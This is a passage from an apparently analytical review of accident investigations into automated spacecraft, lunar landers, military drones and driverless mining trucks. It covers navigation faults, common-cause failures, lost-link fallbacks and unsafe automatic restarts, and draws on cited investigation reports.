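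From then on, DART had increasingly accurate measurements of the direction to MUBLCOM but no reliable measurement of the distance. The guidance software could line the craft up with the satellite but could not control its closing speed.

DART had a collision avoidance system, which activated 83 seconds before impact. If the craft was already moving at its final speed of 1.5 meters per second, it was then about 125 meters from MUBLCOM. But the system took its distance and speed from the same navigation estimate as the guidance software. When DART hit MUBLCOM, that estimate put it 130 meters away and backing off at 0.3 meters per second, a situation that would have posed little danger.

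This is a common-cause failure, and its effect on risk is larger than it may seem. Suppose guidance fails in 1 of every 100 approaches, and collision avoidance fails 1 time in 100 when it is needed. If the two fail independently, 1 approach in 10,000 ends in a collision. Now suppose one in ten guidance failures comes from bad navigation data that also disables collision avoidance. In 10,000 approaches, guidance fails 100 times. Ten of those failures come from bad data and end in collisions, and the other 90 add about one more, for a total of about 11 collisions instead of 1.

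In general, if p is the chance that guidance fails, s is the share of those failures that also disable the safeguard, and q is the chance that the safeguard fails for reasons of its own, then

chance of a collision = p × [s + (1 − s) × q].

Cutting q from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 makes the safeguard itself ten times more reliable, but the number of collisions in this example falls only from about 11 to about 10, because s sets a lower limit. DART's guidance depended so heavily on the navigation estimate that s was probably far above one in ten, and the safeguard gave little protection against the failure most likely to require it.

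Giving the safeguard its own source of information lowers s. The board recommended that future spacecraft of this type sense possible collisions in a way that is "completely independent" of their main navigation sensors. It also criticized the project's analysis of possible faults, which had covered the complete loss of a navigation component but not a component that kept working badly. DART's GPS receiver kept supplying readings that were plausible enough for the spacecraft to use but wrong enough to cause a collision.

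### The lander that rejected correct readings

When a sensor measurement disagreed badly with its estimate, DART's software discarded the estimate and started again from the measurement. The software on HAKUTO-R, the Japanese company ispace's first Moon lander, did nearly the opposite and rejected any height reading that differed too much from its own estimate. The designers included this filter to keep the lander stable if the height sensor broke.

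On 26 April 2023 ispace's lunar lander began its descent from about 100 km and flew normally for an hour. According to ispace (2023), it then passed over the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 km. The height sensor correctly measured a sharp rise in height, but the software classified the jump as a sensor fault and ignored the sensor from then on. By the end of the planned landing sequence, the lander was upright and descending at less than 1 meter per second, as planned for touchdown. The software estimated that the lander's height was zero, but the lander was still about 5 km up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then it fell.

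The filter would have been right if the sensor had failed, just as DART's reset would have worked with an accurate receiver. When two sources disagree, no fixed rule for choosing between them is always right. A third source, such as a camera that measured movement over the ground or matched craters to a map, could have shown which was wrong, but the lander had no visual sensor for measuring its height, according to Payload's *ispace Blames Faulty Hardware for Failed Lunar Landing*.

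ispace traces the error to a change of plan. It moved the landing site after completing its critical design review, the detailed check of a design before building goes ahead, in February 2021. The company ran many landing simulations, but they did not adequately represent the terrain on the new route. Navigation engineers depend on simulation more than most, since they cannot reproduce a Moon landing under Earth's gravity. Dennehy (2023), in *Best Practices for the Design, Development, and Operation*, of spacecraft guidance systems, a NASA guide, therefore recommends independent checks of the simulation models themselves.

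### Range finders in 2025

ispace's second lander, Resilience, crashed on 6 June 2025, also without a correct height. ispace (2025) attributes the crash to the laser range finder, which measures height by timing reflected light. Valid readings came too late for the lander to slow down. They became correct only about 1 km above the surface, according to jatan.space's *Moon Monday #228*. Until then the software had only an estimate, with no altimeter to correct it.

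The last telemetry showed Resilience 193 meters up and descending at 42 meters per second, less than five seconds from the ground. Stopping in that distance would have taken nearly four times the thrust needed to hover. By then, even a perfect height reading may not have prevented the crash.

The company ruled out faulty installation and a badly tilted lander as causes. It concluded that the range finder had probably degraded during the flight or had never performed as well as expected. This model had not flown before. The company used it because the supplier had stopped making the range finder used on the first lander.

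*Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (SpacePolicyOnline, 2025) reports a press conference at which officials stressed that software caused the 2023 crash and hardware caused the Mission 2 crash, and that their software corrections had worked. The evidence that the corrections worked is thin. The lander came down close to its target, which supports the horizontal part of its navigation, but its range finder gave no valid readings for most of the descent, so the flight could hardly test the corrected height filter. ispace also had commercial reasons to present the second crash as a new problem instead of a repeat.

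A later review by a panel led by professors from MIT and Keio University treated the range finder as one part of a larger failure, according to ispace's *External Review Task Force Delivers Report Following Conclusion of HAKUTO-R Mission 2* (2026). The panel's seven recommendations included better selection of suppliers, more resources for testing, and better fault detection and recovery. It also recommended terrain-relative navigation, in which a lander works out its position by matching images of the ground to stored maps. Five of the 12 listed members held positions at ispace, and another worked for Draper, ispace's partner on the next mission.

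Three months before Resilience, Athena, a lander built by the American company Intuitive Machines, failed in much the same way, though its operators had seen the fault beforehand. When Athena reached lunar orbit in March 2025, its range finder picked up signals even with its laser off. Tim Crain, the company's technology chief, told Aerospace America that the team spent three orbits trying to get a clean reading, without success.

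Athena could have stayed in orbit for up to 11 more days while the team worked on the problem. But the Moon turns beneath an orbiting craft, so a delay would have meant a different landing site, outside the crater maps that the landing software used to steer. The team chose to land while the maps still applied, hoping the noise would clear on the way down. The noise did not clear, and Athena hit the surface at 10 to 13 meters per second and tipped over. At impact, its software estimated its altitude at about 400 meters.

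So the operators left orbit, which was a working fallback, for a descent that had none. Their decision was defensible because landing without maps carried its own risk. Spaceflight Now's *Intuitive Machines' CEO points to issues that prevented upright touchdown* (2025) reports that Altemus, the company's chief executive, also listed difficult terrain and lighting among the causes, so a clean height reading might not have been enough.

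For its next lander, the company planned 12 orbits before landing, a larger library of crater maps and a second set of range finders from another supplier. The different supplier matters because identical sensors can share a defect, which could lead to another common-cause failure.

### Ingenuity's last flight

Ingenuity also had a safe state, but only on the ground, where the small helicopter could sit for weeks while JPL's engineers studied its data. In the air, it steered by tracking pebbles and other features between images from a downward-pointing camera, which gave the software its speed over the ground. JPL had designed this system for up to five flights over flat, pebbly terrain. Ingenuity made 72 flights in almost three years, and by early 2024 it was flying over steep sand ripples with few features to track.

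An early warning came on Flight 70, when the navigation began to have trouble, according to SpaceNews's report on the team's December 2024 briefing. On Flight 71, the navigation triggered an emergency landing, and Ingenuity touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 meters per second, five times the speed its designers had allowed for. It appeared undamaged. For Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, the team planned only a short vertical hop, partly to find out where the helicopter was.

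Even a vertical hop has to end in a landing, and Ingenuity needed an accurate speed estimate to land safely. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the helicopter climbed to 12 meters and started down after 19 seconds. About a second later, its software could no longer find enough surface features to track. By 32 seconds, it was on the ground and radio contact had ended. Its speed estimate had probably gone wrong during the descent, so the software did not correct its high sideways speed before landing. Most likely, it then hit the slope of a ripple and pitched over, which snapped all four rotor blades.

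Ingenuity had survived a serious navigation fault earlier, on Flight 6. IEEE Spectrum's *Mars helicopter lands safely after serious inflight anomaly* explains that it landed safely because JPL had programmed it to stop using the camera just before touchdown. JPL added this rule because the rotors would kick up dust, not to handle navigation faults. The rule covered only the final moments of a landing, which was enough on Flight 6. On Flight 72, the camera lost track of the ground at the start of the descent, so the speed estimate had up to 12 seconds to drift.

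The investigators came from JPL, which built Ingenuity, and AeroVironment, which supplied major parts. They had limited telemetry and images. They first suspected that the blades had struck the ground, then concluded that the force of the landing had bent the blades until they broke. Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, said that fatigue or unseen damage from Flight 71 might have broken them just before touchdown. The evidence that the camera lost the ground features it was tracking is stronger, because it comes from data sent during the flight.

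## Drone crash investigations, from lost links to planning errors

Drone crash investigators have to establish both what the aircraft did and what its remote crew could have done about it. In several of the best-documented accidents, the aircraft correctly followed mistaken instructions, which a person or a planning program had sometimes issued weeks earlier.

### Two Global Hawks in 1999

The Global Hawk is a large reconnaissance drone that flies at up to 65,000 feet. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), calls it the most automated military drone then in service. Planners program the whole flight beforehand, including take-off and landing, and the crew mostly monitors the aircraft and operates its sensors.

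On 29 March 1999 a Global Hawk crashed in the desert about 20 minutes after taking off from Edwards Air Force Base in California. It had rolled over at 41,000 feet and dived. According to Time's *The Pentagon Capers*, it had also shut down its engine, erased classified data and set its flaps for a spiral. These actions were its flight-termination sequence, a last resort that lets test-range staff bring down an aircraft they can no longer control.

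The command came from a different test range, at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where a second Air Force team was trying out the termination command before another Global Hawk test. According to the manufacturer's program manager, as reported by Norris, the source of the signal was more than 250 km (140 nautical miles) from the aircraft. The Air Force required staff to check for conflicting frequencies only within a single training area, according to FlightGlobal (2000), and Edwards and Nellis were in separate areas.

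The aircraft's height explains why that rule was inadequate. Radio signals of this kind travel roughly in straight lines, so a transmitter can reach only aircraft above its horizon. If mountains and the height of the transmitter are ignored, the distance to the horizon in nautical miles is about

d = 1.23 × √h,

where h is the aircraft's height in feet. A drone at 5,000 feet can pick up transmitters up to 87 nautical miles away, so it would not have received the signal from Nellis. At 41,000 feet the limit is about 249 nautical miles. The Air Force's board concluded that the drone flew so high that it lost the signal from Edwards and began receiving the next strongest one, as Associated Press (1999) reported. The Air Force then changed its flight procedures.

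The best chance to prevent this crash came before take-off, when someone could have compared the two ranges' plans. Engineers built the termination system to protect people on the ground from a runaway drone, but it accepted a command from the wrong sender and brought down a drone that was under control.

The second accident happened on 6 December 1999. A Global Hawk had trouble regulating the temperature of its electronics, landed at Edwards and came to a full stop. When the crew commanded it to taxi, it accelerated until it was going too fast to make a turn and ran off the runway, and its nose gear collapsed. The mission plan had set the taxi speed at 155 knots (287 km/h).

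Williams (2006), in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, traces that number to a rule in the mission-planning software. If two consecutive waypoints differed in altitude by more than a set amount, the software assumed the aircraft was descending and set the speed to 155 knots, the descent speed. The developers had not expected two taxi waypoints to differ that much in altitude.

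The crew were the last people who could have prevented the accident, but they did not know what speed was in the plan. Williams argued that their displays should have shown it. The planners had much more time, but their process did not catch the error. According to an Air Force accident report from February 2000, writing and validating a plan took three to five weeks, with ten days set aside for validation.

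Williams called the error a software bug in 2004 but wrote in 2006 that the software had been "performing as designed". The second description is more useful because the program correctly applied its rule in a situation its designers had not considered. Testing the software against its specification would not have found the problem.

Williams applies the same phrase to a prototype of the Fire Scout, the US Navy's unmanned helicopter, that crashed on 4 November 2000. Ground handling had damaged its antennas, so its altimeter read 2 feet while the helicopter was hovering at 500 feet. The crew commanded it to land. After it descended 2 feet, the software treated it as landed and shut down the engine. In 2023, the software on ispace's first Moon lander made the opposite error and rejected a correct height reading.

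### Two minutes at Nogales

The most thorough public investigation of a drone crash was done by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency independent of the drone's operator and manufacturer. The drone was a Predator B, the type the Air Force calls the MQ-9, and it crashed near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006 while patrolling the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) gives the sequence of events to the second.

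The ground control station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. If the pilot's console failed, the pilot could take over the other one. But the middle position of one lever locked the camera's iris for the camera operator and shut off the engine's fuel for the pilot. The checklist therefore required the pilot to match the lever positions before switching consoles.

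A log listed 16 console lockups since December, and console trouble had delayed that evening's take-off by almost two hours. At about half past three in the morning, the pilot's console froze again. The pilot was in a hurry and moved to the camera console without using the checklist. Control transferred at 3:32:57, with the lever in the middle position.

An engine failure warning appeared four seconds later, but the system used one alarm tone for every fault. A technician heard it and thought the satellite link had failed. The pilot saw the aircraft losing height but did not know why. The crew thought the second console might have frozen too, so they switched off the ground transmitter to start the lost-link program. They expected the program to make the aircraft climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set route until they could reconnect. Telemetry ended at 3:35:03.

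The program started but couldn't make the aircraft climb without engine power. The Predator B glided below the ground antenna's line of sight and hit the ground at about 3:50. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to Customs and Border Protection, it came down within 100 yards of a house. No one was hurt. The second console had been working all along, and the NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognized the failure quickly. The crew had about two minutes to do this, but cutting the link made it impossible.

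The aircraft had other fallbacks, but the fuel cutoff disabled them too, a common-cause failure like DART's. When the engine stopped, the aircraft switched to battery power and shut off equipment to save electricity, including the backup satellite control link. The automatic ignition system did not work without the satellite equipment. The aircraft also shut off its transponder, so air traffic controllers could no longer identify it or read its altitude.

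The lost-link program had faults that would have mattered even with the engine running. Another pilot had set its initial altitude at 9,000 feet and never raised it, although the aircraft had moved to an area that required a higher one. A contractor had picked the waypoints using a satellite-image website, and nobody used any other source to check that the route avoided populated areas. If the link never came back, the aircraft would crash somewhere along that route when its fuel ran out. The NTSB recommended sending such an aircraft to a safe place to crash.

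The pilot had only 27 hours on this type of aircraft, and Customs and Border Protection had approved him to fly it only with an instructor in the control station. The instructor, who was the person most likely to have saved the aircraft, was in another building across the ramp. The pilot phoned during the emergency, but by the time the instructor arrived and noticed that the levers were in the wrong position, the link was already off.

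The NTSB named the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the instructor's absence in its statement of probable cause. Its recommendations put more weight on the design, and a similar incident supports that emphasis. In July 2004 the engine of an Altair, a closely related drone, stopped during a Coast Guard test after a switch between consoles, apparently for the same reason. That crew used a checklist and restarted the engine. Investigators could not reproduce the console lockups that led to the Nogales crash, so the cause of the lockups is still unknown.

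Johnson and Shea, two safety researchers who studied the crash, find it ironic that greater reliance on autonomy makes the remaining interaction between people and the machine more important. Williams describes an Army accident that supports their point. A Shadow, a small Army drone, was damaged when its automated landing system failed. The crew sent a command to shut down its engine, but the damaged antenna could not receive it, and the control station's software kept the command pending. When the same station then took control of a second Shadow that was approaching to land, the software sent it the pending command, and that aircraft also crashed. The crew had no clear indication that the command was still pending.

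### The Fire Scout that did not turn back

In the Nogales crash, the lost-link program ran, but the aircraft could not carry it out. On 2 August 2010, a Navy Fire Scout failed to follow its lost-link program even though it could fly normally. The helicopter was about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland, when its operators lost contact. It was supposed to return to base but flew about 23 miles north-northwest into the restricted airspace around Washington. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reports that it was about 40 miles from the city.

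The operators regained control by moving to another ground control station, according to FlightGlobal. This took about 20 minutes according to Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010), or about 30 according to IEEE Spectrum's *Fighters Nearly Sent to Intercept Runaway Drone That Veered Off Course*, which draws on the New York Times. During that time, only the operators could turn the helicopter around, and the military's remaining option was to intercept it.

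The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" and restricted Fire Scout flights. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that a user's action contributed to the error. These accounts rely on what Navy officers told reporters, which is much weaker evidence than the NTSB's second-by-second record, and they do not explain how the software went wrong. They do show that an untested or badly tested fallback can fail the first time it is needed, and that a second control station was valuable because it did not depend on whatever had failed in the first.

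In such cases, the military may have to bring down its own drone. The Air Force did so with an MQ-9 in Afghanistan in September 2009, according to Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010).

### Watching without being able to help

Global Hawks have also crashed after long periods out of contact. On 20 August 2011, a controller at Beale Air Force Base in California lost every link to an EQ-4B, a version that relays communications, over Afghanistan. The controller followed the procedures but could not reconnect. Radar showed the aircraft flying on until ordinary turbulence upset it and it fell from 51,000 feet. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Questions Remain over Cause of Global Hawk Crash* reports that investigators could not determine a clear cause. The loss of the links had left them little data to examine.

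Some gaps in contact are deliberate. After a Global Hawk crashed near Rota, Spain, investigators found that the squadron had not followed 2015 guidance from its parent wing's commander, who had asked for complete command and communication coverage on all flights. Air Combat Command, which oversees these units, found that similar flights since 2015 had gone ahead with known and "acceptable gaps" in coverage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A gap makes no difference on a normal preprogrammed flight, but it matters if something goes wrong before contact resumes, as with a spacecraft between contacts.

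A crew may be unable to help even when its link to the drone works. In June 2017, one of a Global Hawk's navigation units supplied false data about the aircraft's roll, which made it roll and dive until it broke apart. A contractor crew was operating it from Palmdale, California, while airmen monitored the flight from Beale, according to *False Navigation Data Caused Global Hawk to Nosedive, Break Apart* (2018).

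Helios, an experimental high-altitude drone, broke up in turbulence in June 2003 even though its pilot was in contact with it throughout. Its designers had given the pilot only autopilot-style inputs. According to the accident report that Williams quotes, the control panel did not let the pilot steady the aircraft directly or recognize that it was about to go out of control. The pilot was therefore no more able to prevent the accident than if the link had been lost.

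### Sorting accidents by cause

Researchers have read and categorized large numbers of drone accident records to find out how common each cause is.

Williams's 2004 review covers accidents from the Army, Navy and Air Force. Williams sorted them into broad groups, chiefly human factors, maintenance and aircraft failures, then divided the human factors cases by type, such as a procedural error or a poorly designed display. An accident could belong to more than one group, so the shares for one aircraft can add up to more than 100%.

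| Drone | Service | Period of records | Accidents | Aircraft failure | Human factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | Army | 1989–2004 | 32 | 50% | 47% |
| Shadow | Army | 1989–2004 | 24 | 42% | 21% |
| Pioneer | Navy | 1986–2002 | 239 | 65% | 28% |
| Predator | Air Force | 1999–2003 | 12 | 42% | 67% |
| Global Hawk | Air Force | 1999–2003 | 3 | 1 case | 1 case |

The differences between the services come partly from how people flew each drone. A pilot standing beside the runway landed the Pioneer and the Hunter by sight with a radio control box, and left and right were reversed when the drone flew towards the pilot. Landing errors account for 46 of the Pioneer's 68 human factors accidents. The Shadow had a launcher and an automated landing system, so it did not need such a pilot, but failures of the landing system account for 6 of its 24 accidents.

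The Air Force percentages rest on very few cases, and the records behind all the percentages are thin. Williams had only a brief description of each Pioneer accident. Because most drones were much cheaper than crewed aircraft, the services investigated drone losses less thoroughly, and until shortly before the review the Army had classified drones as vehicles instead of aircraft. The Air Force investigated in more detail but released only summaries to the public. Williams classified the accidents using the causes stated in the reports, the opinions of safety center staff and personal judgment.

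A second study of the Predator shows how much judgment can matter in assigning causes. Nullmeyer, Herz and Leonik, researchers for the Air Force, attributed 12 of the drone's 15 serious mishaps between 1997 and 2003 to mechanical problems, according to FlightGlobal. Williams found human factors in 8 of 12 Predator accidents from 2000 to 2003, and aircraft failures in 5. If Williams's 12 accidents are among the 15, the second study must count at least 9 of them as mechanical, while Williams's total is no more than 7 even with two maintenance cases added.

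Counting one main cause per crash instead of several could explain part of the gap, since an engine failure followed by a crew mistake belongs to both of Williams's groups. But it cannot explain why Williams found so few mechanical cases, so people reading the same kind of record seem to have disagreed about what went wrong. The second study also attributes 12 of the 15 serious Predator crashes from 2004 to 2006 to human factors, and concludes that the main cause was shifting from machines to people. The shift may be real, but Williams's figures suggest that human factors were already common before it.

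Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008), in *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, used a more systematic method. They coded all 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents reported to the Air Force Safety Center for fiscal years 1997 to 2005, using the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). They looked for recurring combinations of operators' errors and the supervision, working conditions and organizational decisions behind them. A shared scheme makes different coders' results easier to compare, but it can't recover details the investigator didn't record. The results also depend heavily on what a coder counts. In an earlier Air Force analysis by Tvaryanas, which Williams summarizes, the design of the controls and displays came up in 89% of Predator accidents but was a cause in only 44% of those.

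### How much of the record concerns autonomy

None of these studies has a general category for accidents in which the automation made the wrong choice. A rough estimate from Williams's totals is 7 of 310 accidents, or about 2%, counting the six failures of the Shadow's landing system and the Global Hawk taxi accident. The Pioneer, a drone mostly landed by hand, accounts for more than three-quarters of the 310 accidents. Without it, the share is 7 of 71, or about 10%.

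Both figures are probably too low. Williams classified the taxi accident under human factors because the planning process was so complicated, although a rule in a program had produced the error. Other accidents in that group may also have begun with automation. The counts leave out the 1999 termination-signal crash, which predates the Air Force records in the review. An accident count would also miss the 2010 Fire Scout flight, which ended without a crash. Unlike the database of spacecraft safe-mode entries, these counts omit the times a lost-link program worked, so they cannot show how reliable the programs were.

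Even if the true share were several times higher, hardware and remote crews would still account for most of the accidents, so the individual cases are more useful evidence about unsupervised operation than the totals. Nearly all of them involve automation in Frost's sense, where people made the choices beforehand. The investigators could identify the rule, lever or stored altitude responsible.

Williams suggested two remedies in 2006. One was to keep pilots able to intervene and better informed about what the aircraft was going to do. This is hard because people who work with automation are known to become worse at noticing its errors and taking over. The other was to build automation that could respond sensibly to events its designers had not anticipated, a field Williams described as still in its infancy. Such a system might have handled the sloping taxiway at Edwards. If it had failed,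 investigators might not have found one specific rule to correct.

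## Mine investigations of driverless trucks and dozers

Unlike a drone, a driverless haul truck can respond to most problems by stopping and staying put. Many of the accidents that mine regulators have investigated involved trucks doing this. Some trucks braked too late to avoid another vehicle, while others slid when they braked or drove off again as workers were about to climb aboard.

### How autonomous haulage works

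Mine staff map the haul roads in the control system, which gives each truck a route made up of lanes that it follows using satellite positioning. The lanes around an excavator change as the digging moves, and the software can switch a lane from one side of the machine to the other. Staff can also set speed zones and lock areas to keep trucks out.

The control system clears each truck to drive a stretch of lane ahead, which miners call its permission line. If another vehicle crosses the line, the truck brakes. Trucks also carry sensors, including lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to detect obstacles the system doesn't know about. These sensors cannot tell a tumbleweed from a vehicle. Mine staff whom Haight and Burgess-Limerick consulted for a US government research institute said that the sensors also work poorly in reverse and that trucks have backed into things (*Automation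 Experience with a Global Perspective*, 2023).

Driverless trucks share the mine with crewed dozers, graders, water carts that wet the roads, and light vehicles such as pickups. The crewed vehicles normally carry a site-awareness system, which broadcasts their position so that driverless trucks can keep clear of them. A screen in the cab shows the driver where the trucks are and where their permission lines run. A vehicle without the system needs an escort vehicle that has it.

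A controller told Pascoe, a researcher at Curtin University in Western Australia, that each controller looks after 25 trucks on average, whereas a crewed mine has 40 drivers who can think for themselves. Controllers cannot see the road surface and depend on people in the pit to tell them when it is wet. Some now work in cities far from the mine. Haight and Burgess-Limerick also quote Chirgwin, who studied several control rooms and saw controllers work for up to six hours without a break, often because nobody could replace them.

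### Sixty-one incidents in Western Australia

Haight and Burgess-Limerick looked for accident records internationally but found detailed ones only in Australia. They also searched records of 91,957 US mining injuries and near misses from 2010 to 2020 and found none that involved automated mining equipment.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick's main source is the Western Australian regulator's public database of short incident summaries, which runs from January 2010 to May 2021. They found 61 incidents with automated equipment, 53 involving haul trucks and eight involving drill rigs. In 18 of the truck incidents, about a third, a crewed vehicle entered a truck's permission line and made it brake. Seven of those 18 ended in a collision. Ten trucks lost traction on wet roads, and another ten incidents followed mechanical or electrical failures. A few incidents had little to do with automation. In one,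 lightning struck a truck and blew up a tire, which they count in favor of automation because the cab was empty.

The database omits incidents that mines did not have to report, so a truck that brakes smoothly for a pickup probably never appears in it. BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia kept fuller records. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, evaluated 998 incidents there, involving trucks with and without drivers. Driverless trucks had far fewer incidents than crewed ones, but of different kinds. Loss of traction made up 27% of the driverless trucks' incidents, compared with 19% of the truck incidents in the state's database. The dozers that clean up around excavators were involved in the most incidents. The software could move a lane into a dozer's work area, and a truck would surprise an operator who was not watching the screen.

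One of the drill incidents shows that people can step in if a machine is slow enough. In May 2018 an autonomous drill rig crossed a line of cones into an area where a crewed drill was working, because its updated boundary in the control system was wrong. Workers noticed and called the control room, which stopped the rig about 15 meters from the other drill. A haul truck at 40 km/h would cover that distance in less than 1.5 seconds, which is too little time for such a call.

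### A road that existed only in the control system

On the night of 16 August 2014, a controller at Jimblebar directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and make a loop that would bring it under an excavator's bucket. The driver of an oncoming water cart did not know the truck was going to turn, and tried to get out of the way too late. The collision slightly injured the driver and badly damaged the truck.

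According to *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from Western Australia's safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, the intersection and the loop were in the control system, but nobody had signposted or marked them on the ground or told the drivers of crewed vehicles about them. The truck detected the water cart but, at about 40 km/h, could not stop in time. WorkSafe WA attributed the accident partly to the mine's inadequate process for planning and assigning new roads. In effect, the mine's staff had to keep the roads in the software identical to those on the ground.

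The water cart had a screen that could have shown the driver the truck's path. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found the same display in several other incidents. In March 2016 a water cart driver saw an approaching truck on the screen and judged there was enough room to turn. The truck braked, its wheels locked and it hit the cart. In June 2019 another water cart driver, with a light tower shining through the windshield, misread a truck's position on the display and stopped three meters from it. In December 2014 a light vehicle came within about four meters of a truck because the driver was looking at the screen, which was between the front seats and out of the normal line of sight.

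These drivers had some warning but misjudged it, missed it or were distracted by it, so better displays would probably help. Better displays would not have changed what happened in January 2018, when a light vehicle failed to give way at an intersection and passed less than 10 meters in front of a truck that was braking for it. The driver did not stop or report the incident. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop, though they are guessing from a short summary. Such trust would be dangerous on a wet road, where the truck might not be able to stop.

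### Stops that make a truck slide

Braking is a safe response only if the tires grip the road. A truck going down a slope at speed v needs at least this distance to stop:

d = v² / [2g × (μ cos θ − sin θ)]

Here θ is the angle of the slope, g is gravitational acceleration (9.81 meters per second squared) and μ measures the grip between the tires and the road. In July 2017 an empty driverless truck was descending a curved 7-degree ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost traction. Using illustrative grip values, a truck at that speed on that slope could stop in about 32 meters if μ were 0.4, but would need about 113 meters if μ were 0.2. Halving the grip from 0.4 to 0.2 therefore more than triples the stopping distance on this slope, while on a level road it would double it. If μ fell below about 0.12, the truck could not stop.

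The tires also need grip for steering. If braking uses all of it, the truck slides out of its lane in a curve.

In the July 2017 incident, the truck first braked moderately and slowed to 9 km/h while staying in its lane. When it crossed the edge of its programmed path, it applied its hardest level of braking and slid sideways into the windrow, a bank of earth beside the road. Someone had probably put too much water on the ramp. The truck's data showed it had operated as designed, but University of Queensland researchers suggest that emergency braking during a slide may not have been the best response. A similar incident in February 2016 supports this view. That truck lost traction, got back into its lane and stayed there for about 45 meters. When it crossed the edge again, it braked heavily, slid about 20 meters and stopped about four meters outside the lane.

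Both trucks were already in trouble before the hard braking, and the summaries don't mention any test of whether gentler braking would have worked better. The Jimblebar records show the danger of abrupt stops more clearly. Pascoe and colleagues found that trucks stopped immediately when they lost the network, and that these stops often took them out of their lanes. Trucks also slid when their sensors suddenly detected an object. The fallback for lost communication was therefore a hazard in itself: although a parked truck is safe, stopping abruptly can put it in another vehicle's path.

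Researchers disagree about whether driverless trucks lose traction more often than crewed ones. Pascoe and colleagues describe the ways driverless trucks lost traction at Jimblebar as new and more frequent. Haight and Burgess-Limerick say nobody knows how the risks compare in general, although they think an alert, experienced driver would probably notice a wet road and slow down. Drivers also warn each other by radio. Driverless trucks have no sensor that recognizes a wet road, so they depend on traction controls and on people to set speed zones.

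In March 2019, an empty driverless truck at BHP's Jimblebar mine lost traction in sudden heavy rain and slid into the path of a loaded driverless truck. No one was hurt. According to ATN's *WA examining autonomous truck collisions*, the empty truck was moving at about 14 km/h and the loaded one at 27 km/h. BHP confirmed that it had not yet applied its speed restrictions to the fleet. The regulator ordered the mine to put adequate controls in place while it investigated.

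### Trucks that started again

Restarting after a stop can also be dangerous. On 11 February 2019 a driverless truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in Western Australia hit a parked one at low speed. The West Australian newspaper reported that the moving truck had been reversing when it lost its wireless connection and stopped. When the connection returned, the truck's lidar detected the parked truck behind it and the truck stayed where it was, but then it reversed into the parked truck.

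Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, said, "This was not the result of any failure of the autonomous system." Burton, who covered the accident for Reuters, reports that no people were involved, that the newspaper cited no sources for its account, and that Fortescue declined to comment directly on that account. Haight and Burgess-Limerick nevertheless conclude that there was clearly some kind of error involving the connection between the truck and the control room. If the newspaper was right, their conclusion is more convincing than Gaines's, because a truck that detects an obstacle and then drives into it has not done what its owner wants, even if every part was working. If the newspaper was wrong, too little is public to say what happened.

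The Queensland authorities gave a fuller account of a similar accident at the Goonyella coal mine. According to Australia's Mining Monthly's *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, the driverless trucks lost communication, so the operator of a crewed excavator lowered its bucket to the ground and left the cab. The connection returned while the operator was on the way back. A truck already in position started reversing and hit the excavator before the operator could move the boom away. No one was hurt.

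Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines said the equipment had no defects, while a representative of the mining union called the accident a failure of safety systems. These statements can both be true, because the truck probably operated as programmed after an outage, and the mine's procedures did not prevent it from doing so while a worker was outside a cab. The inspectorate told mines to review how they restart after losing communication.

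In another restart, on 29 December 2019, two workers in Western Australia came within a few steps of serious injury, according to WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021). A trailer that provided part of the mine's wireless coverage had failed, and two driverless trucks had stopped. The mine sent two operators to drive them away manually. Everyone assumed that the trucks had lost their connection and could not move on their own.

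In fact, both trucks were still connected. They had stopped because nearby vehicles had lost communication, and the control system was keeping a safety zone, or "bubble", around those vehicles that blocked the trucks' way. The trucks were in exception mode, a temporary halt that ends when its cause disappears, and not in suspended mode, in which workers may approach. To resolve the problem, staff deactivated the disconnected vehicles one by one. When they deactivated the last one, its bubble vanished and the trucks resumed their last command, sounding their horns twice and driving forward. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other stepped aside as the second truck drove past.

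The operators could have checked the trucks' mode lights, which would have shown that the trucks were not suspended. WorkSafe WA suggests that earlier communication problems may have made them less alert to the danger. The trucks also had no way of detecting a person about to board. But the trucks started moving because staff, who were wrong about why the trucks had stopped, took a step meant to make the area easier to deal with. SOHO's operators made a similar mistake when they took the spacecraft out of safe mode without knowing why it had entered that mode.

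Automatic restarts are useful when a truck has stopped to let a pickup pass, since a mine could hardly send someone to restart it each time, but they are dangerous when people think the truck is out of service. JPL did not use automatic restarts for Cassini's ordinary command sequences, which stayed canceled after a fault until engineers restarted them. WorkSafe WA asked mines to define the states in which a person can safely approach a truck and to make those states recognizable in the field, but it did not ask them to abolish automatic restarts. It also asked for robust communication networks and told mines to consider moving stranded trucks by remote control to keep people away from them.

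### The dozer at Wilpinjong

The supervisor of a driverless machine can be present and connected to it but busy with another one. On 27 May 2019 a trainee at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales was supervising three semi-autonomous dozers from a trailer, with an experienced operator as instructor. The dozers pushed rock and earth along parallel strips of ground called slots. After the operator did the first push by remote control, a dozer could make up to 12 passes on its own before it needed attention.

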